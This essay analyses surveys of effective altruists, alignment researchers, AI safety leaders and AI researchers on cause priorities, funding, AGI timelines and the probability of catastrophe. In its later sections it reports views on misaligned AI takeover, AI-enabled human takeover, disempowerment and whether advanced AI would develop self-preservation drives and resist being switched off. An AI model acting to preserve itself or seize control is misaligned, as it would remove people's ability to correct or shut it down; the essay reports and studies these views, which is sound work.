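The average answer in 2024 was neutral, slightly less favourable than in 2022, but the responses formed two groups, one that tended to agree and one that tended to disagree. A divided group can have a neutral average. For example, if five people rate the statement 1 for strong disagreement and five rate it 5 for strong agreement, the average is 3 even though nobody is neutral.

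The published percentages for 2022 show the same thing in a milder form. In that wave 46% agreed, 37% disagreed and the remaining 17% were neutral. If everyone who agreed had chosen 4 and everyone who disagreed had chosen 2, the average would have been

0.46 × 4 + 0.17 × 3 + 0.37 × 2 = 3.09

That is almost exactly neutral, though only about one person in six held a neutral view. David Moss, one of the researchers, pointed this out in a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, disputing another survey team's finding that members were lukewarm about longtermism.

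Moss also pointed out that the statement is strong. Someone who thinks the far future matters enormously, but no more than justice or present suffering, should disagree with it. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a different statement of longtermism. Because the question changed, the drop to 46% two years later doesn't show that support for longtermism fell.

### Digital minds and long shots

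The survey also asked whether respondents agreed that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. This statement is the closest to Bostrom's vision of a settled universe, because his largest estimates of the future population depend on people who live inside computers. In 2022, 27% of respondents agreed and 43% disagreed. Support rose slightly in 2024, but the average response still leaned slightly towards disagreement, and the most common answers were "strongly disagree" and "neither agree or disagree".

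People can reject this statement for different reasons. Some may doubt that a computer could ever feel anything, while others may expect digital minds to exist in huge numbers and suffer. Still others may think humanity will never build them, or will die out first. Longtermists can also reject it, since Bostrom's calculation of 10^16 future lives on Earth doesn't depend on digital minds.

That calculation does require treating a tiny chance of an enormous benefit as equal to a smaller, certain benefit. Respondents were divided on this too. In 2022, 66% were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact. But only 37% endorsed being roughly neutral about risk even if that raised the odds of having no impact, and 41% disagreed.

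Anyone who accepts all of Bostrom's argument should agree both that the long-term future matters most and that people should be roughly neutral about risk. If respondents took the statements at face value, at most 37% of them accepted the whole argument. The true figure was probably lower, because some who were neutral about risk presumably weren't longtermists.

### The gap between more and less engaged members

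Respondents rate their own engagement with EA on a five-point scale. The highest level is for people who are heavily involved, such as those who help lead an EA group or work at an EA-aligned organisation. For the 2024 results, the researchers compared people in the top two levels with everyone else.

More engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term work for humans. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity or the year they joined.

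In the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% gave it only to near-term ones such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, 26% gave it only to longtermist causes and 31% only to near-term ones. The rest rated both kinds equally highly or preferred something else, such as animal welfare.

A critic who meets only the people who run EA organisations will therefore get a distorted impression of the membership, because they will hear a lot about AI and the long-term future and might never meet the people who joined because of malaria. Even so, highly engaged respondents would spend about 60% of the movement's resources on other causes. The leaders are a small part of that group and may differ from the rest. At a 2019 forum, EA leaders wanted more resources for AI, and fewer for global health and farm animals, than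 members did in the December 2023 survey.

The critic could fairly reply that leaders' opinions matter more because they decide where most of the money goes. That is a good reason to study leaders when predicting what EA institutions will do, but it doesn't justify attributing the leaders' beliefs to everyone who gives to a bednet charity.

The gap also affects the survey's own averages. The published figures imply that about 57% of the people who answered the question about resources were highly engaged, since

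0.57 × 38.9 + 0.43 × 29.7 ≈ 35

If less engaged people are underrepresented, as the researchers suspect, the true average for longtermist causes is lower. Suppose that only 20% of the movement is highly engaged, and that the less engaged people who answered are typical of those who didn't. The shares would then be

Longtermist causes: 0.2 × 38.9 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 31.5%

Near-term work for humans: 0.2 × 29.6 + 0.8 × 45.8 ≈ 42.6%

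The near tie in the published results would become a clear lead for work that helps people alive today. Nobody knows whether the right figure is 20%, but a lower figure would make the lead larger.

### Why engaged members favour AI

Support for focusing on AI and the long-term future may grow as people learn more. Moss thinks it may also reflect departures, because people who dislike the focus may leave. In a later survey, 16% of respondents dissatisfied with EA complained that it paid too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism.

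Grayden, a reader of the report by Elsey and Moss, suggested that the scale favours people who work directly on EA causes over those who earn money elsewhere and donate it. For example, a surgeon who has given a fifth of her income to malaria charities for ten years might rate herself below a student who began running a university group last autumn.

The 2024 results fit this explanation. Among highly engaged members, 42% said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 12% of less engaged members, who were much more likely to rely on giving. Another reader added that 80,000 Hours had pushed careers in AI safety and that AI jobs had come to dominate its job board. If more EA jobs are in AI, more of the people the survey counts as highly engaged will work on AI, even if global health donors are just as committed.

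### Whether people who prioritise AI are longtermists

The cause ratings don't show why someone puts AI first. They might do so out of longtermist concern for the distant future, or only out of fear for their own children. A reader of the 2024 results asked whether the researchers counted AI as a longtermist cause, given that many members think it could be dangerous within ten years.

The researchers answered that they had not classified the individual causes in 2024. In earlier reports, they had grouped AI with other causes that the same people tended to support, and had called the group "longtermist" for convenience. But they did find that people who rated AI more highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category and less to the near-term ones. These people were also more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most.

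The allocations are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers labelled the category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". A parent who feared AI only for their children's sake would probably have put AI in that category too. Agreement with the statement about the long-term future is a better test because the statement doesn't mention catastrophes. The researchers report a strong link between agreeing with it and prioritising AI.

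Even so, the percentages show that there must be many exceptions. About 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI a top or near-top priority, while 46% had agreed in 2022 that the long-term future matters most, and agreement fell slightly between the two waves. Even if everyone who agreed also rated AI highly, at least

70% − 46% = 24%

of respondents must have rated AI highly without accepting strong longtermism. The calculation combines two waves, so it is only approximate, but it gives the lowest possible figure. The real one is higher if some longtermists put AI lower down. Thorstad's objections to Bostrom's arithmetic would give these people little reason to change their priorities.

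### What the ratings imply about doom

The cause questions don't cover members' p(doom), their timelines, or whether they think superintelligence could make the future wonderful. Two people who both call AI the top priority might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 90%, and one might want a worldwide ban while the other works at Anthropic.

The ratings still give a rough check on Olvera's claim that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority. Someone who believed that would presumably call AI a top priority, unless they thought nothing could be done about it. Only 35% of respondents called it one, so people with that belief were probably no more than about a third of those who answered in December 2024. They may have been far fewer, because many people would also call AI a top priority if they thought the chance of extinction was only 5%.

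## How members misjudged one another in the 2024 AE Studio surveys

The Effective Altruism Survey collects members' own opinions. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran two smaller surveys in which it also asked people to predict what others in their community thought. About 250 active effective altruists answered one, and about 125 alignment researchers answered the other. Effective altruists expected the movement to be more focused on AI than they were themselves, so critics who exaggerate that focus may have got the impression from members.

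### How the surveys worked

AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, effective altruists were eligible if they worked on a particular cause for more than five hours a week, and alignment researchers if they currently had grant funding.

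Respondents rated a series of statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each statement appeared first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community as a whole believes X".

The later question can expose a mistake that an ordinary survey would miss. Suppose ten colleagues all find a weekly meeting useless, but each believes the other nine value it. A survey of their own opinions would show that nobody likes the meeting, but not why nobody has proposed cancelling it. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. It could make members of a movement keep quiet about doubts that most of the others share.

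The method could also make well-informed respondents look wrong, because they had to pick one answer for a whole community. If 45% of members agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 25% disagree, a well-informed person might answer that the community agrees. If everyone did that, 100% would predict agreement, although only 45% agree. AE Studio suggested that it would be better to let people predict the full spread of opinion.

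### What people thought and what they predicted

| Question | Respondents' own view | Their prediction |
|---|---|---|
| How promising is work on AI risk, from 1 to 5? (effective altruists) | 3.84 | 4.43 |
| Should longtermist causes be EA's primary focus? (effective altruists) | About 25% agreed | More than 40% thought the community agreed |
| Will AGI arrive within five years? (alignment researchers) | Most did not expect it | They thought their colleagues did |
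| Are alignment research and making AI more capable mutually exclusive? (alignment researchers) | They generally disagreed | They thought their colleagues agreed |

On the scale for AI risk, 4 means "somewhat promising" and 5 means "very promising". Effective altruists therefore thought well of the cause but expected others to be clearly more enthusiastic. Based on AE Studio's test statistic, a randomly chosen prediction would be higher than a randomly chosen person's own rating about three times in four, if ties count as half. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare, and research on choosing causes and giving effectively most promising, but they had predicted that AI and existential risk in general would come first.

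The "more than 40%" figure for longtermism is the share of respondents who thought the community as a whole agreed. Respondents did not estimate what percentage of members would agree. AE Studio also published two figures for agreement with a related statement, that EA's shift towards longtermism was positive. The main text gives about 25%, the same as for the statement about EA's primary focus. Cameron Berg, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment that about 30% agreed and about 35% disagreed. Berg's breakdown is more detailed and probably more reliable.

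On those numbers, opponents of the shift outnumbered supporters by five percentage points. Even in a random sample of 250 people, that difference would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the gap doesn't show that members regretted the shift. The result on EA's primary focus is much clearer, with about 45% disagreeing and 25% agreeing.

### Alignment researchers' timelines

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that researchers overestimated how close their colleagues thought superintelligence was, as they did with AGI. Someone new to the field might have concluded that nearly everyone expected AGI by 2029 and kept their own doubts private.

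These answers are more than two years old, and the five years don't run out until spring 2029. Forecasts have changed several times since. Even Kokotajlo, whose median forecast for AGI is mid-2029, thinks the 2024 majority is slightly more likely than not to be right. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that AGI was plausible by 2030. It still thinks so, but since early 2026 it has considered 2030 to 2035 more likely, giving neither period more than half of the probability.

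Others have moved towards earlier dates. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, spent years expecting AI progress to slow down. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had, partly because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time seemed to be growing faster than before.

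### Whether the respondents were typical

AE Studio intended its EA survey for people who were not involved in technical alignment work. But it asked them to predict the views of the whole EA community, which includes people who do that work and presumably rate it highly. Some of the gap on AI risk therefore comes from the design. Suppose alignment researchers make up a share s of the community and all of them give AI risk a 5. The community's true average would then be

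3.84 × (1 − s) + 5 × s

If s is 15%, the average rises to 4.01. To reach the predicted 4.43, s would have to be about 51%, which is far too high to be plausible. So leaving these people out explains only part of the gap.

The recruitment may explain more. AE Studio listed the charities to which 164 of the effective altruists directed their $40:

- 81 chose an animal charity;
- 56 chose one that works on global health or mental health;
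- 22 chose a fund for the long-term future or a biosecurity organisation;
- 5 chose Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities.

Animal charities thus received 49% of the donations. Respondents to the much larger 2024 Effective Altruism Survey would have given near-term work for animals only about 24% of the movement's resources. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who thinks AI safety already has plenty of money might give $40 to an animal charity instead. But it suggests that AE Studio reached an unusually large number of animal advocates. If so, respondents who predicted strong support for AI safety may have misjudged only the survey's sample, not the wider movement.

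The donations also affected who took the alignment survey. One respondent heard about the survey through the AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt, and took part largely to earn the camp the $40. This person wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the survey's 93 donations, although only 7 respondents said they were involved with it.

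The same person found in the public data that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing AI or slowing it dramatically, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. The overall figure of more than 60% therefore depends on who counts as a researcher. Berg answered that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding and about 75% had done the work for more than a year, and that this was the population AE Studio wanted to survey.

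### The dispute with Rethink Priorities

In its first write-up, AE Studio said that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism" and that they considered AI less promising than global health or animal welfare. Moss challenged both claims in the comments, using results from the Effective Altruism Survey, and debated them with Berg over several replies.

Berg and Moss disagreed about who counts as engaged. Berg argued that Moss's data came from a much broader group, while nearly everyone in the AE Studio sample was highly engaged. Moss replied that his survey contained more highly engaged people than Berg's, including over 500 who worked for EA organisations and about 800 who worked directly on a cause. Both of these groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. Elsey and Moss report that highly engaged respondents as a whole also rated those two causes above global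 poverty in the 2022 survey.

The donation list weakens Berg's position further. AE Studio had about 250 EA respondents but donated on behalf of only 164, so about a third didn't meet the five-hour rule or didn't choose a charity. Berg later split the respondents by how long they had been involved and found no significant difference in their views of AI. But this is a poor test of engagement, because a person can follow EA for ten years without doing much.

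Berg and Moss also disagreed about the word "promising". AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities asks how highly EA should prioritise it. Someone can call every cause very promising but still has to choose among them when dividing a budget. Moss added that the word might suggest something young and undeveloped, which could describe animal welfare but hardly global health, one of the oldest and largest causes. Berg conceded that Moss had more precise questions and a larger sample, and that people deciding what to do should give Moss's results more weight.

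The argument over "lukewarm" was also about how survey responses were distributed. Moss pointed out that respondents to his own survey split into two camps over the statement that the long-term future matters most. Berg said "divided" would have been the right description if AE Studio's results had shown the same split, but they had a single peak near the middle.

Both surveys could be right, because they asked about different things. Someone might think the long-term future matters more than anything else, yet want EA to keep working on several causes. They might also support longtermism but think EA's leaders handled the shift badly, or feel it isn't their place to judge other members' priorities. Such a person would strongly agree with Moss's statement but give AE Studio a neutral or negative answer.

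Berg argued that Rethink Priorities had found the same thing in a survey of people dissatisfied with EA, some of whom complained that it neglected animals and global health. Moss pointed out that this result came from only 38 people, eight of whom mentioned animals and four global poverty. Complaints from so few dissatisfied people don't show what active members consider most promising.

Moss's evidence is strong enough to reject AE Studio's broad claim that active effective altruists prefer global health and animal welfare to AI. But he and Berg agreed that at least a significant minority think the movement has gone too far towards AI and the long-term future. The AE Studio data also show that respondents saw themselves as less enthusiastic about AI than the typical member. That finding holds even if they were unrepresentative, because each gave both their own view and a prediction of other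 members' views.

### Whether members were following the money

AE Studio suggested that members infer what the community believes from what its funders support. It said that the best-funded causes matched members' predictions of the community's views more closely than members' actual views. It attributed this to large funders such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which considered existential risk far more important than ordinary members did.

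The amounts of money don't fit this explanation well. Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, roughly 12% of its $2.8 billion total, according to a LessWrong analysis quoted by the Longterm Wiki. The share was higher in 2024, the year of the surveys. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million. The foundation says its giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, so its 2024 total was probably around $670 million, and those commitments were about a quarter of that.

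Elsey and Moss also compared the budget members wanted with an estimate of what the movement spent in 2019. The movement had spent more on global health than members wanted, and less on AI and animals. A member who judged the community by its spending alone would probably have predicted that members put global health first.

There is little sign of a sudden surge before the surveys either. Using *Historical EA funding data*, a compilation of published grants, one reader calculated that money for longtermist causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while money for global health fell by 9%. These figures are rough because the original compilation left out several funders. However, AI had been receiving a growing share of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants.

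AE Studio's explanation would be better if it included what the money buys. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. Its cohorts have grown from five fellows to around 100. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life, $250,000 spent on bednets would save about 45 people, but few effective altruists would meet them. AI safety grants fund people whom members meet at conferences and whose posts they read, so AI can seem to dominate the movement even when most of the money goes elsewhere.

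Funding can't explain all the mistakes, though. Effective altruists thought their community valued high intelligence about 2.5 times as much as it did, and underestimated how much it valued hard work and the ability to get on with people. Alignment researchers were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues would be. In these cases, people seem to have expected their community to match its reputation for being clever, worried and sure that AGI is near.

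Alignment researchers were much better at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues favoured. They correctly predicted a preference for interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI systems) and tests of those systems over theoretical work. People can learn those preferences from published papers, but private doubts about timelines are harder to see.

### The turn of 80,000 Hours towards AGI

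Members could also have judged the movement's priorities by those of its prominent organisations. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so anyone who came to EA through its career advice would have had good reason to think the movement put AI first.

80,000 Hours went further in March 2025, too late to have influenced the AE Studio results. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It would keep its older articles and podcasts online, but do little or no new research on careers outside AI and less to build the wider EA community. Its job board could still list jobs in other areas, but they would have to meet a higher standard.

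80,000 Hours acknowledged that some people would disagree about timelines, the danger, or whether it should give up covering many causes, and it did not claim to speak for the movement. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed, and said that not everyone who wants to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI.

Some members still objected to the pivot. In *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a young newcomer said the change might be justified but was uneasy about the lack of transparency and consultation. Another critic argued that choosing between causes was the core of effective altruism, and that 80,000 Hours was now telling people this work was finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal in order to do good. This is a fair defence of the organisation, but it doesn't help a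 student who wants advice on whether to work on AI or malaria.

### Where funders have turned since

Coefficient Giving has also moved towards AI since the surveys. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger said more capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field now lacked money and people more than good ideas. The smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund put 86% of its 2025 grants into AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

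But the largest single change in 2026 favoured global health. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion for the year (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), more than six times what it spent on technical AI safety in 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell forecasts that its own grants could exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million the year before.

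Coefficient calls its increase a one-off surge. It is giving more now mainly because it expects donors to have much more money in the coming years, and it wants to fund the best opportunities now and help charities grow enough to use the later money. AI is a secondary reason for giving sooner. The foundation thinks that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that far fewer people will later need aid such as vaccines and bednets.

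## What AI safety leaders said in February 2026, compared with outside experts

The 2024 surveys were mainly about priorities, so they give little indication of how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for their estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and other work on existential risk. Among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Researchers who build AI have given much lower estimates, and most forecasters have given even lower ones.

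### How likely the leaders thought a catastrophe was

Answers ranged from 5 to 95%, with the middle half between 14 and 50%. The most common answers were between 20 and 29%. The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine people answered 70% or more. If those nine averaged 80%, the other 50 averaged about 26%.

These figures are a better test of Olvera's claim that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a minority within AI safety, and the claim holds for this group. No more than about a quarter of the respondents gave an answer above 50%, though a quarter would still be a large minority. Their answers covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so even fewer can have put extinction alone above 50%.

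The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of the danger from all causes, including a nuclear war or an engineered virus that killed everyone. Most of the group were probably thinking mainly of AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another expected that competition between companies and countries would produce superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of it.

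### Whether disempowerment would be bad

Several respondents said they didn't consider every loss of human control a disaster. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a large influence on what happened, even after humans as they are today no longer existed. A third did not count futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many of their values.

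So two people with identical expectations could give very different answers. Suppose both see an 8% chance of extinction, a 12% chance that hostile or indifferent AI takes control, and a 20% chance that benevolent AI ends up running the world for good. One would answer 40% if they counted every permanent loss of control, while the other would answer 20% if they counted only the bad cases. The published percentages don't show how many AI safety leaders favour a handover, but the comments show that some would accept one.

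Other respondents were less optimistic about disempowerment. One thought that giving up control would probably go badly however people had aligned the AI, so disempowerment would make extinction likely too. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

### When they expected AGI

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer uses them yet. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight respondents also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030.

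More than a tenth of jobs, such as barber and builder, require physical work, so AI that could do every desk job wouldn't meet the definition. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work on computers. Including physical jobs makes the leaders' dates look later than those in forecasts that cover only cognitive work, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

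A reader of the results thought the leaders agreed suspiciously well, and pointed to Kokotajlo, whose January 2026 forecast gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Shlegeris replied that these are different kinds of spread. The survey shows how much 59 people's best guesses differ, while Kokotajlo's range shows how unsure one person is. Fifty-nine people could all give 2033 as their median even if each person's range spanned a century.

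People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Even in a random sample of 59 people, a correlation that small could easily arise by chance.

### What they wanted more of

Respondents also rated whether the community should put more or less effort into each risk, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover had the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. In this scenario, a person or group uses an obedient AI to seize power, perhaps to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Work on better futures, the cause MacAskill argues for, scored +0.51.

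Misaligned AI takeover, the danger in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, scored −0.14 on average. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards less.

The leaders were judging where the next dollar or worker should go, and misalignment already gets a lot of both, so a negative score doesn't mean they had stopped worrying about misaligned AI. One commenter also suspected that respondents had understood the task differently. Some may have wanted every area to grow and voted "more" throughout. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another, and the largest existing programme is the obvious one to cut.

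When respondents chose up to three fields that should get significantly more resources, they most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people more than money. They disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether using AI to do alignment research is a real strategy. Sceptics said it amounts to building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

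### Who was missing from the summit

A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers chose attendees partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which Jan named after the offices in Berkeley and Oxford where many of its supporters work. According to Jan, the organisers then sent out reading that included widely read memos by some of the most prominent supporters, and several of these memos called for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Jan said the organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the consensus of the field's leaders. Jan guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

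One of the organisers accepted that the guest list leaned this way but thought Jan exaggerated the effect of the reading. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did poorly. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but didn't have the data to confirm this and conceded that the reading had some effect.

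Another commenter named five groups outside the main cluster: MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions, and Anthropic. A summit attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter who made the list also complained that only a few people in each group lead its thinking, so a gathering this large averages their views with those of many followers.

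Reading the memos could have inflated the +0.78 for human takeover, since that was what they promoted. The guest list's effect on the 25% is harder to judge, because the missing groups would pull in opposite directions. Ten more people from MIRI who all answered 95% would raise the mean from 34% to about 43%, while ten academics who answered 5% would lower it to about 30%. No guest list could remove the selection effect on who enters the field, which probably affects the leaders' estimates of both AGI dates and risk.

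### Rob Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to a similar group of about 117 people, who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. He first asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely that outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

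Bensinger's 30% and the leaders' 25% don't show that the field has become slightly calmer, because Bensinger asked about a different event. He set no deadline and counted only losses that come from AI. He also asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, which doesn't require anyone to die or lose control. Readers disagreed about how large a loss "drastically" implied. Bensinger himself would have included a loss of 10% of the future's value, whereas others thought most of the value had to be lost. MacAskill expects even surviving civilisations to achieve only about a tenth of what they could, so on some readings of "drastically" a fairly pleasant future would count.

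The result also depended heavily on who replied. On the second question, respondents from MIRI averaged 80% and those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. Five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI.

In another survey from about the same time, 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their median for the next 50 years alone was 5%. Only one of the 43 who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which Bensinger thought might have made low answers seem more normal.

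Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. On the survey question closest to his prediction, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He reported the failed prediction with the results. Although he knew the field well, he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were, much as respondents did in the AE Studio surveys.

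### What AI researchers in general expect

Most people who publish AI research don't work on catastrophic risk. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In one version of the risk question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

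This question is closer than Bensinger's to the one the leaders were asked. But it covered only AI, which should lower the researchers' figure, and it had no deadline, which should raise it. Neither difference looks large enough to explain the fivefold gap between the medians.

A mean three times the median implies that a sizeable minority of researchers were much more worried than the rest. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who ran the survey with colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good future.

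Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. About 14% of those invited took part. If many others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to trust the results less than they should.

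The wording of the question affects the dates. In the 2023 wave, the researchers' median date for AI that could match humans across the board was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), though a machine that can do everything people do should be able to do their jobs. The leaders' date of 2033 is therefore either 14 or more than 80 years earlier than the researchers', depending on which question seems closer to the one the leaders answered. The researchers also answered more than two years before the leaders, when AI was much weaker.

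The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was more alarmed than any other group in these studies, including the leaders and researchers. They answered a version of the 2023 question before the event, and their mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably worried already.

The latest wave of AI Impacts' survey, from December 2024, had over 1,000 respondents. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't imply that they had come to share the leaders' estimates, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has ample reason to want a slowdown.

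### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

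Field also compared the average answers of different professions, on a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
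| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professions barely differed over whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but they differed far more over whether people could still switch it off. An engineer can accept much of the theory about AI drives and still think that someone will be able to shut the system down.

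The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that also supported Field's research.

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Either percentage would be misleading if reported alone. The two views are compatible, since a person may think the public debate exaggerates the risks and still want the people who build AI to take precautions.

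Field suspects that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea, central to Bostrom's case, that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources and survival. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

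The evidence that ignorance causes the scepticism is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that the risks are overstated, which explains about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also tested persuasion by giving each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed respondents' views. One short text may be too little to change someone's mind, but if sceptics had lacked only the arguments, a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, might have moved them a little.

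### What forecasters expect

Researchers know how AI works, but that doesn't make them good at predicting the future. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits people with a record of accurate forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes and debating one another. About half were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, and the rest were experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

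Individual estimates of the chance of extinction varied enormously. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

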